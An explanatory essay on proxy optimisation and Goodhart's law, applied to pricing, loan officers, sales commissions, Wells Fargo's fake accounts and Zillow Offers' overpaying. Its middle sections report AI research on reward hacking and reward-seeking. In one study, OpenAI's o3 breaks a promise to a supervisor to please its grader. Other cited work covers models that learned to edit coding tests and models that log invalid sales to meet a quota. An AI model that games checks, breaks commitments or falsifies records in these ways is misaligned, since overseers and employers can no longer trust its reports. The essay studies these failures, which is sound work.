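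Neth's replacement, *Actual Balance*, is easier to check. It holds if something the proxy omits is currently above its minimum and pushing it to that minimum would always leave things worse than they are now. When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually does harm. Suppose the lamp shop charges $80 and earns $8 per buyer approached. With a price floor of $50, a program that maximises sales ends up earning $5 per buyer approached, so the condition holds. With a floor of $65, the same program ends up earning $8.75, so the condition fails and the shop gains.

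Neth concludes more generally that an objective covering everything people value is too complicated to write down, while one narrow enough to write down is open to proxy failure. A firm that wants only profit faces a milder form of this dilemma, because it can state its objective and just has to wait for the profit figures. But money is one of Neth's examples of a narrow objective, so an owner who also cares about staff or customers faces the full dilemma, with profit as the proxy.

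Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this failure in their model. One is to hold everything outside the score constant. If the lamp shop fixed its margin at $30 and rewarded sales, the program could raise its score only by finding more buyers, and each sale would add $30 in profit. The other is to keep revising the score, which works if people can react quickly compared with how fast the machine changes the world. Neth objects that choosing each new score requires measuring the same attributes that were too difficult to measure in the first place.

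### When deals and profit cannot conflict

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that there is rarely a proxy that stays safe however hard people push it. The paper calls a pair of objectives *hackable* if they rank some two policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising one objective can never lower the other.

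Suppose the lamp shop can charge only $90, $80 or $70. Each cut raises both sales and profit, so the pair is unhackable. The conflict appears once the program may quote prices at random:

| Pricing policy | Sales per 100 buyers | Profit per 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Always $90 | 10 | $500 |
| Always $80 | 20 | $800 |
| Always $70 | 30 | $900 |
| $70 to 55% of buyers, $90 to the rest | 21 | $720 |

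The mixed policy sells one more lamp than a fixed price of $80 but earns $80 less. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system may use any randomised policy, two objectives are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them treats every policy as equally good. For the lamp shop, every extra sale would have to add the same profit. The same result holds even if the system considers only policies that score close to the best on the proxy. If the system chooses from a finite list of policies, though, every objective has at least one different, non-trivial objective that never conflicts with it.

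This definition is strict, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. In the table, a program that maximises sales would choose $70 for everyone, which is also the most profitable option. They cite earlier experiments with hand-built proxies in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the one that scores best on a repaired reward, and proves that the pair of objectives can then be unhackable. A firm might similarly settle for knowing that its new pricing program beats its old one on both profit and sales.

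### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao and colleagues measured how the true objective changes as optimisation continues. They studied reward models, which are programs trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and then used to score a language model's answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels.

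They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is used. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores serve as rewards for training the language model itself. A firm does something like best-of-n if it trains a model on past deals to predict profit, has an agent draft 1,000 offers, and sends the one with the highest predicted profit.

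Gao and colleagues tracked how far optimisation had moved the answers from the original model's. Their measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed these formulas, where α and β are constants fitted to the data:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

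In both cases the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, like the lamp shop's profit curve. It peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores that declined less, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The larger of two language models did not overoptimise sooner than the smaller one. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which the search reaches answers unlike any the proxy learned from. The sales agent's 1,000 drafts would carry the same risk, since the offer with the highest predicted profit is likely to be unusual.

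They also calculated the benefit of periodically training a new proxy on fresh data. Over a fixed total distance d, k rounds add βd log k to the gold score, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes retraining as helpful but with diminishing gains.

These experiments used language models from the GPT-3 generation, and a model served as the "true" objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. It adds that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

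The initial rise is not guaranteed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a test of a legal reasoning model, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33% over three early checkpoints, while the proxy reward rose. The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions, but the decline was clear in a comparison on 320 questions. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had got right before training, and improved on only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

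*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other possible curves, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. The shape of the curve depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. If a proxy overstates every option by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring of n options does no harm.

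That reassurance is weaker for deals because a firm can also decline every offer. A model that overstates the profit on every deal by $500 will still pick the best of ten offers. But it will also approve a deal that loses $300, because it predicts a profit of $200 and declining has a known profit of zero.

### Why pressure changes the outcome, and when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random decision trees. They paired true rewards with proxies that matched them more or less closely, and varied the optimisation pressure by changing how strongly the training method favoured high-scoring actions over random ones. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased. This is a share of the cases they chose to simulate, so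 it does not estimate how often businesses have the problem.

Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point inside a many-sided solid, and its coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and moving in that direction increases the reward. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both. Eventually the path reaches a wall of the solid and has to turn along it, and moving in the new direction may reduce the true reward.

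A sales team rewarded for closing deals can at first close more by answering enquiries it used to ignore, which also raises profit. The target stays the same, but once the team answers every enquiry, the main way left to close more deals is to concede more to customers.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping optimisation in time. It requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Optimisation should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. This threshold is 50% of the steepest rate if θ is 30 degrees and 87% if θ is 60 degrees, so optimisation stops earlier when the proxy is less trustworthy.

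The early-stopping rule prevented the true reward from falling in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule has to stop as soon as *any* true reward within angle θ of the proxy might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds. A firm that has never compared its deal counts with its eventual profits has no basis for choosing θ, so early stopping is of limited practical use.

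### Pursuing deals or pursuing the score

The theory so far assumes that the system maximises the proxy itself, here the number of deals closed. A system trained on deal counts might instead learn to maximise the recorded number. The two aims lead to the same behaviour while the record is accurate, but to different behaviour when, for example, the agent can mark a deal as closed in the sales database without a customer's signature.

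Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 model for this second aim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A simple program that adjusts lamp prices cannot be reward-seeking by this definition, because it has no representation of a grader.

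Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took saved copies of o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. In the other, the documents reversed these preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, though it needed the tool to finish a coding task.

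A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. In both cases, it usually did what the grader rewarded rather than what the leaders wanted. An early copy broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two conditions also widened from the early copy to the late one in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

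Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two other models that learned to pass coding tests by editing them. One, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

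This is good evidence that reinforcement learning *can* make a model more responsive to its grader, but the main trend comes from one training run. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was smaller and less certain. Højmark and colleagues did not test sales agents, so it is unknown whether training on deal counts would have the same effect.

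The difference would matter to a firm that tried to correct its agent by auditing margins on large contracts. An agent that had learned to value profitable deals would protect margins on every contract, while a reward-seeking agent might protect them only on the large ones and keep underpricing the rest. The audited figures would look excellent in both cases.

### What limits the search in a real sales system

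Some of the theory's assumptions describe sales well. A deal count omits margins, later costs and the risk of non-payment, and a seller who has run out of better ways to win customers usually has to accept lower margins, higher costs or more risk to close more deals. The assumption that a proxy stays fixed forever is less realistic, because managers revise targets. The theorems also describe where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there. A salesperson may never come close to that end point, but pricing software might reach it before the first profit figures are available.

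Most sellers also work from a price list or need approval for large discounts. These limits keep margins above some minimum and rule out many of the policies in Skalse and colleagues' theorem. However, a price floor alone still allows other concessions. An agent that cannot go below $60 for a lamp might offer free delivery, a longer warranty or a year to pay.

The number of customers also limits a seller's losses. The lamp shop can lose at most $40 on each of 100 buyers, or $4,000 in total, if it gives the lamps away. That limit assumes that the same 100 people come whatever the price, but free lamps would probably attract more.

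A budget can even bring the goal of buying more homes closer to the goal of making a profit. Suppose the home buyer has $30 million and more willing sellers than it can afford. If it offers 5% below its estimates, it pays about $292,000 for a home worth $300,000 and can buy 102 homes. If it offers 2% above, it pays about $307,000 and can buy only 97. It can therefore buy more homes by paying less for each, although it could also do so by switching to smaller homes. The budget stops having this effect if investors supply more money whenever the company buys more homes.

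Without a binding budget, a shortage of sellers doesn't protect the company. When it offers 2% above its estimates, it already buys from 98% of the sellers it approaches. If it raises its offers to 10% above to win over the rest, it gains about two more homes per 100 offers, and its average loss on a $300,000 home grows from $6,800 to about $30,000.

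## What happens when people are paid by the deal

A commission influences a salesperson much as the reward per sale influenced the lamp shop's pricing program. But the program could change only the price. A salesperson also decides how carefully to check a customer, when to close a deal and what to write in the records, and can use any of these decisions to raise the number of deals counted.

### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

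The management scholar Steven Kerr described the problem in a 1975 article, which he updated twenty years later. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) observes that most organisms find out what earns a reward and then do it, "or at least pretend to do" it, often neglecting everything else. A bank that pays staff for each loan while hoping that borrowers will repay is a clear example.

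Boettger and Greer (1994) defended such arrangements in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that large organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that seems to ignore one of them may be deliberate. This defence works for the bank only if something other than pay, such as a strict credit committee, protects repayment.

Economists approached the question from the other side. If people respond so strongly to pay, why do so many employers offer a fixed wage? Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, answer that most jobs involve several tasks and employers can measure only some of them. A loan officer has to win customers and also check whether they can repay. The bank can count the loans, but it can't see how careful the checks were. A simplified version of the argument has four steps:

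1. Suppose the officer's work is worth c × k to the bank, where c is the weekly hours spent closing loans and k is the hours spent checking borrowers. Neither task is worth anything without the other.
2. On a fixed salary, the officer is willing to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how they are divided. The bank asks for an even split and gets 20 × 20 = 400.
3. The bank adds a commission for each loan. An hour of closing now earns extra money and an hour of checking doesn't, so the officer works 50 hours and spends them all on closing. The bank gets 50 × 0 = 0.
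4. A smaller commission leads to the same split, because closing still pays more than checking. Unless the bank finds a way to measure checking, it does best with no commission at all.

This explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good, objective measure of output and its staff respond strongly to incentives. The all-or-nothing result depends on the officer not caring how the hours are divided. An officer who took pride in careful checking would give up only some of that checking for a small commission, so the bank might gain from paying one.

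Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, finds that pay based on a measure that differs from the employer's objective generally fails to produce the best possible behaviour, even from a worker who doesn't mind risk. Such pay works better when the actions that raise the measure also raise the objective. Suppose a salesperson has a free afternoon. One customer will sign today in return for a discount that removes all the profit. Another would bring $5,000 in profit but needs three afternoons of demonstrations. A commission per deal favours the first customer.

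### Loan officers paid by volume

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a trial at one of the largest American commercial banks. The bank's small-business loan officers in New England had always earned a fixed salary. In 2005 the bank moved about half of them to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount of money they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they made decisions.

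A merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and the bank put the officers on one system into the trial. Assignment wasn't random, but the two groups' applications and loans showed no significant differences in 2004. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers over two years.

The bank wanted its officers to find new customers, but neither the number nor the quality of applications changed measurably. Instead, the officers approved more of the applications they received, 59% compared with 44% to 51% in the comparison groups. After adjusting for differences between officers and months, Agarwal and Ben-David estimate that the bonus led to 31% more loans and made the average loan 15% larger. About 17% of the loans were for more than the customer had requested, compared with 3.5% among officers on a fixed salary.

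The share of loans that fell at least 90 days behind within a year was 5.2% in the bonus group and 4.2% in the comparison group. The difference looks small because it is averaged over all the loans. If an officer on a fixed salary makes 100 loans, about 4.2 of them default. On the bonus, the same officer makes 131 loans, and about 6.8 default. The 31 extra loans therefore add about 2.6 defaults, a rate of about 8.4%, which is twice the rate under a fixed salary. This calculation attributes the whole increase to the extra loans, although some of it probably came from lending too much to customers who would have got a loan anyway.

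The damage came from looser terms, mainly larger loans, and from poorer screening. The approved applications looked as good on paper as before and carried similar interest rates. But the officers gave credit scores nearly twice as much weight in their decisions, and their own risk ratings about two-thirds less. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that the officers were overlooking unfavourable *soft information*, meaning what they learned from interviews and other impressions, though the two researchers could not observe this information directly.

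Officers lost their bonus if reviewers judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. This quality check did not prevent the rise in defaults, perhaps because the files looked sound.

A statistical model fitted to the 2004 loans still predicted defaults among the 2005 loans made by officers on a fixed salary, but not among those made by officers on the bonus. The predictions failed only for loans larger than the customer had requested. This is extremal failure, because the bonus had pushed lending beyond the range of the data used to fit the model.

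An earlier version of the paper, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), found that loans made at the end of the month were more likely to go bad. Officers may have lowered their standards as the month ended.

The bank's risk managers reviewed the trial every month. In early 2006 they reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank put everyone back on a fixed salary. The bank evidently did not think the growth was worth the risk, although interest from the good extra loans might have covered the losses from the bad ones.

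The bank had introduced the bonus partly because competitors already paid this way. In a model by Heider and Inderst (2012), banks facing more competition may sensibly choose pay that rises steeply with loan volume, ignore soft information and lend too much, because finding customers has become so important. So volume pay isn't necessarily an oversight, but the New England officers did not find the new customers that would have justified it.

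Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested loan officers who only had to approve or decline applications. They recruited 206 officers from Indian banks, who made 14,369 decisions on real applications for small-business loans of $3,000 to $10,000. A bank had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew how its loans had turned out and could pay the officers accordingly. They assigned the pay schemes at random:

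| Pay per decision, in rupees | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Declined | Chance of repayment above which approving pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | Any |

The last column follows from the other three. With the reward and penalty, for example, an officer who approves a loan with repayment probability p expects to earn 50p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two-thirds.

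Each session contained six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one that the bank had originally rejected. With the volume bonus, an officer earned 120 rupees for approving all six and 80 for approving only the four good ones. With the reward and penalty, the officer earned nothing for approving all six and 200 rupees for approving only the good ones. These were meaningful sums, since the median officer's normal wage was about 125 rupees an hour.

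The volume bonus raised the approval rate from 71% to about 79% and reduced profit per approved loan by up to 5% of the median loan, or about $320. Approved loans earned an average of $710 across the whole experiment. If they earned that much without the bonus, 71 approvals out of 100 applications would earn about $50,000, and 79 approvals at $390 each would earn about $31,000. Total profit would fall by more than a third despite a ninth more loans. This uses the largest estimate of the loss, so the true fall may be smaller. Lending stayed profitable on average under every scheme.

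The reward and penalty took defaults into account, and they improved decisions with little loss of loan volume. Officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had defaulted, and profit per approved loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan, or about $220.

Most of the visible harm from the volume bonus came from officers approving loans more readily. They did not read significantly fewer sections of each file than at baseline, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out less careful screening. They also rated the same applications as up to 0.3 standard deviations safer, even though the ratings didn't affect their pay and nobody reviewed them. They may have noticed fewer warning signs, wanted to justify approvals they had already decided on, or persuaded themselves that the loans were sound. A bank that relied on these ratings could mistake a worse set of loans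 for a safer one.

Officers on the volume bonus did not approve every loan, although they would have earned more by doing so. Cole and colleagues attribute this partly to concern for their careers. Older officers, who had less of a career ahead of them, made less effort. When reading sections cost money, a 60-year-old read about 10% fewer of them than a 30-year-old. Officers from private banks, where good work probably leads to faster promotion, made more effort than those from public banks, but their effort fell sharply when they were offered the volume bonus. Career concerns should be stronger at a real bank, where a bad loan can cost an officer a promotion or a job.

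### Moving deals to suit the commission

A commission can reduce profit even if it doesn't change the number of deals closed in a year. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) examines a large supplier of business software that paid salespeople a higher commission rate the more they sold. The data cover nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of about $350,000 and an average discount of more than 30% (Kwak, 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*).

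*Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), a blog post on the research, gives a typical scale for quarterly commissions, from 2% for someone who sells $100,000 of software to 25% for someone who sells $8 million. Salespeople start again at the bottom of the scale each quarter, so they earn far more commission by closing four large deals in one quarter than by closing one in each of four quarters.

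Suppose a salesperson has already reached the 25% rate, and a customer is ready to buy for $350,000 next quarter, when the rate will be back at 2%. The salesperson could offer a further 10% off to close the deal now:

| | Closes next quarter at $350,000 | Closes now at $315,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | $7,000 | $78,750 |
| Company keeps | $343,000 | $236,250 |

The company loses $106,750 on a customer who would have bought anyway. This example uses the two ends of the scale, so most real losses are smaller. A salesperson having a poor quarter has the opposite incentive, to delay a deal until it can count towards a better quarter.

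According to the blog post, 75% of sales closed on the last day of the quarter and 5% on the first day. For each deal, Larkin compared the salesperson's commission with what it would have been one quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much extra discount the salesperson gave to close in the quarter with the higher commission. The discounts given to shift the timing of deals cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue, roughly as much as it paid in commissions.

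Commissions may not be the only cause of quarter-end discounts. A reader with 25 years in the industry commented on Kwak's article that managers press for deals at the end of a quarter, and that customers have learned to wait for the discounts. This could explain a general rush, but Larkin found lower prices specifically in the quarters when closing suited the individual salesperson. Larkin also ruled out that the company was simply charging different customers different prices.

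The 6% to 8% cost of the scheme doesn't account for any extra effort it encouraged. Kwak suggests this effort might even make up for the loss, and suspects experienced salespeople would see any new plan as a pay cut. Managers who defended the scheme said they needed it to keep their best salespeople.

### Inventing the deal

Some salespeople add deals that customers never agreed to. In September 2016 an American regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), fined the bank Wells Fargo $100 million because its employees had secretly opened accounts in customers' names to reach sales targets and earn bonuses. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016), the bank also had to pay $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles.

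The CFPB's consent order, *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2016), reports the bank's own analysis of the period from May 2011 to July 2015. Employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised, and may have funded them by moving customers' money without their knowledge. Including credit cards, the total was more than two million. Both figures count suspicious accounts, some of which may have been genuine.

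The bank had to refund about $2 million in fees charged on about 85,000 of the suspicious deposit accounts, an average of roughly $1.30 across all the suspicious deposit accounts. It also faced $185 million in penalties over the invented transactions, or about $90 for each of the two million accounts.

After its own investigation, the Wells Fargo board reported that managers had not accurately told it the scale of the sales violations. The board learned only from the 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for them. It is hard to blame so many dismissals on a few dishonest people. The bank later ended its sales goals.

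*How Salespeople Game the System*, by Gardner, Wong and Butler (2025), draws on interviews in several industries and identifies eight common kinds of gaming. They include falsifying data, inventing customers and *sandbagging* (holding back sales for a later period). Interviews can show that these practices exist in many industries, but not how often they occur or how much they cost.

### When paying by the piece works

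The standard counter-example is Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In the mid-1990s it moved its installers from hourly wages to a payment for each windscreen they fitted. The economist Edward Lazear found in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the gain came from the same people producing more, and most of the rest came from the new pay attracting and keeping faster installers. Profits also rose.

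Safelite could trace a faulty installation to the person who did it, and that installer had to redo the work without pay. An installer who rushed a job therefore risked having to spend more time on it later.

The installers also had little control over the terms of each deal. They did not set prices, so they could not fit more windscreens by accepting less profit on each one, and customers with broken windscreens needed new ones whoever fitted them. A loan officer, by contrast, can decide who gets money and how much, and a bad loan may look sound for months. Paying by the windscreen was safe at Safelite because each extra one was worth about as much as any other, and because workers bore much of the cost of the faults they caused.

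Dropping sales incentives can also hurt sales. *Eliminating Sales Commissions* (Fowler, 2013) explains why the software consultancy Thoughtworks abolished commissions in 2013. According to a later note, the company restored them in 2018 after an "unacceptable reduction" in its ability to sell. This is one firm's judgement without published figures, but it suggests that the commissions had done some good.

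### From salespeople to software

A sales quota in a language model's instructions can have an effect similar to that of a bonus on a person. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test in which AI models record confirmed sales from a day's emails. It is the last day of the quarter, and the valid sales fall short of the quota. The emails also mention invalid sales, such as one that belongs to a colleague and one with too large a discount. A model can reach the quota only by logging at least one of these, so the researchers counted any model that reached it as having gamed its instructions.

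This was one of eight tests of gaming, and it had one of the three highest average rates. Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most tests. Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed the least. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are not a guide to current models.

The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. Gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tests and 43% on the others, which include the sales test. Training on other tasks can therefore make a model more likely to game a quota, even if it has never been rewarded for a sale.

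Some causes of human behaviour don't apply to software. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument depends on the officer having limited hours, so that closing deals takes time away from checking them. Software can often do both, which makes poor screening easier to avoid. Looser terms remain a problem because offering a discount or a larger loan takes no time.

Concern for reputation restrained the Indian loan officers, but it can't restrain a pricing program. Training may keep a language model from cheating, though more reliably in some cases than in others. With more time to reason in the sales test, the Claude models gamed the quota less often, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed it more often.

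Software also searches more thoroughly than people. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) examined how salespeople decide when to give up on a call. They relied on simple rules and put too much weight on a few striking phrases, which often came late in the conversation. A trained AI agent used a wider, changing set of cues and performed substantially better. Salespeople who are busy answering objections may overlook many ways to raise their deal count that software would find.

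Software can log every offer an agent considered, so a firm can run the same cases again with a different target and compare the results. Cole and colleagues had to recruit 206 loan officers to make a similar comparison. However, a log can't include profit figures that don't exist yet. At the New England bank, more than 130 officers handled some 30,000 applications over two years, so risk managers could stop the trial before most of the possible loans were made. Software could decide the same 30,000 applications in a day, but none of its loans could be 90 days overdue until at least three months later.

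## Zillow Offers: buying more homes at a loss

Zillow, an American company best known for its property listings website, began buying and reselling homes in April 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business, and the division that ran it lost $881 million before tax that year. Software, pricing analysts and managers all influenced what Zillow paid for a home. The company and its investors gave different accounts of what went wrong.

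The financial figures come from Zillow's results. Most of what outsiders know about its internal decisions comes from the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the investor Jeremy Jaeger filed on behalf of shareholders. It draws on five former employees, whom it identifies only by their jobs, and on articles in The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider based on interviews with staff. These accounts mostly agree, but they may not be independent, because the same people could have spoken to both reporters and lawyers. Lawyers also choose testimony that helps their case.

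### How Zillow set its offers

According to the complaint, an offer usually took four steps:

1. An owner asked for an offer. Zillow normally started from its Zestimate, a computer estimate of the home's current value that anyone could look up on its website.
2. Pricing analysts adjusted the estimate. Other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. Zillow offered the owner the price at which it expected to resell.
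3. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the home and subtracted the cost of repairs to reach a final offer. An owner who accepted could choose a closing date between 7 and 90 days away.
4. Zillow repaired the home and put it up for sale.

Zillow therefore had to predict prices three to six months ahead. It told investors that it aimed to resell homes within 2% of break-even, before interest. According to The Wall Street Journal, it wanted no more than a 2% profit because owners who felt cheated might discourage others from selling to it.

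Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, told investors in February 2021 that "we're not targeting making money on the transaction itself". Zillow planned to grow until its costs per home fell, and to sell customers mortgages and other services. In 2019 Barton had set a target of 5,000 homes a month and $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years.

### Too much profit and too few homes

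Zillow earned an average return of 6.7% before interest on the homes it sold in the last quarter of 2020, and 5.5% on those it sold in the first quarter of 2021. House prices were rising faster than its models had predicted, so its offers were too low to attract enough sellers, and it bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, fewer than planned. At a meeting that spring, a senior vice president told colleagues, "This is code red," according to The Wall Street Journal.

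A former data scientist remembered hearing that the company was making too much money on each home and gaining too little market share. The data scientist's team ran Goals Pacing, a dashboard that compared progress with targets and that executives could open at any time. It showed daily figures for each stage of a purchase, from the owner's request to the completed deal. The complaint's list of dashboard items, which may be incomplete, includes no measure of resale profit.

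Under Zillow's policy, managers were right to see a 5.5% return as a problem, because it was well above the 2% limit. Higher offers would reduce the return and attract more sellers. But the 2% range did not account for overheads such as marketing, software and office staff. In the first half of 2021, the division lost $118 million before tax even though its homes were returning more than 5%.

The 4,051 homes it sold in those six months contributed an average of about $18,700 each after interest. If overheads had stayed the same, another 6,300 homes contributing the same amount would have covered the loss. If each extra home had only broken even, selling more could not have covered the loss unless lower costs or other services made up the difference. Other services were not yet making up the difference. On its third-quarter call with investors, Zillow (2021) said about 70% of its home-purchase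 mortgages came through Zillow Offers, but the mortgage division lost $6 million before tax that quarter.

### Project Ketchup

In the spring of 2021, Zillow began an effort, known to staff as Project Ketchup, to buy more homes and catch up with Opendoor, its largest rival. Inman, a property news site, reported that some employees received T-shirts and water bottles with the project's name on them.

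Zillow raised its offers mainly by adding an amount to the price automatically. A former pricing analyst described filling in a spreadsheet for each home, and the system then added an amount labelled OCS, for Offer Calibration System. Analysts could change other values in the spreadsheet but not this one. In one case, the analyst valued a home at $800,000 and the system added $75,000.

The analyst first saw these add-ons around March, on about 10% of offers. By the summer they applied to nearly half of all offers, and by September to 90%. The former data scientist estimated that a first round of increases around the start of June raised offers by 4% on average, and that the total increase reached 7% to 8% by July. These figures are two people's recollections, but The Wall Street Journal separately reported automatic add-ons of up to 7%.

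Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. The data scientist recalled that by about August, the company knew it would catch up with the pace it needed for its annual goal. The data scientist did not think the company removed the add-ons at that point, and the pricing analyst saw them continue until November.

One employee in southern California told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50% to 60%. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said, as quoted by Inman. Barton told investors that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to Zillow. His figure covered the whole life of the business, while the employee may have been describing one region at its busiest. They may also have been counting from different stages, since far more owners ask for an offer than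 wait for an inspection and a final price. The 74% figure is therefore weak evidence about the company as a whole, though purchases clearly rose.

Several employees said they had raised concerns. The pricing analyst told a manager that the add-ons were distorting values, and got no reply. Other analysts complained to the machine learning team in the company's chat system. The pricing analyst said the team was "completely adamant" that the add-ons were correct. Zillow judged analysts partly on the accuracy of their valuations, so the add-ons also made the analysts' results look worse.

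The data scientist asked a superior whether Zillow was worried about paying too much, and the superior replied that the company was willing to take more risk. A renovations manager in the south-east recalled local managers saying that the company was overpaying on purpose, on instructions from its leaders. If so, those leaders already knew what they were being warned about. An accountant told Business Insider that the plan included losing some money at first to gain market share.

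### Checking accuracy on the wrong homes

In February 2021, before most of the add-ons, Zillow's chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, defended its pricing on Bloomberg television. He said that when owners refused Zillow's offer and sold the ordinary way, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. Two weeks later, the chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, called the two prices "virtually the same".

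This check used real sale prices, but only for homes that Zillow had failed to buy. Adverse selection makes the error on refused offers a poor guide to the error on accepted ones. If the offers owners refused were about equal to the market price, the ones they accepted may well have been above it, so the result could even have been a warning.

A small average difference can also hide large errors. Suppose Zillow offers $300,000 for each of two homes and both owners refuse. One home then sells for $330,000 and the other for $270,000. The average difference is zero, but Zillow would have lost at least $30,000 on the second home.

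Zillow was still earning more on resales than it wanted to at the time, so the check did not hide an existing loss. Rising prices would have made up for some overpayment. But a test of the offers Zillow made in 2020 could not show whether offers 7% higher would be accurate.

The pricing analyst said that managers sometimes asked why a home Zillow owned had not sold after 60 or 90 days. The analyst always concluded that it would have sold at the analyst's own price and that the add-on was to blame. These reviews were a more useful check because they looked at offers that owners had accepted, but they covered only slow-selling homes, and the analyst had an interest in the answer.

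### The losses and the closure

On 17 October 2021, Bloomberg reported that Zillow had stopped making new offers on homes for the rest of the year. The company blamed a shortage of labour, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that it soon became clear Zillow had paid too much. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) described a Bank of America review of more than 300 Zillow homes that reached the same conclusion. Analysts at KeyBanc found that Zillow was listing 66% of its homes for less than it had paid, by an average of 4.5%. In Phoenix the share was 93%.

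On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The Homes division, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers, lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Some press reports gave smaller figures for the loss. Michigan Public (2021) reported about $304 million, which was only the write-down, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported more than $380 million, which left out interest and some other costs.

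The table combines figures from Zillow's results with purchase numbers in the complaint:

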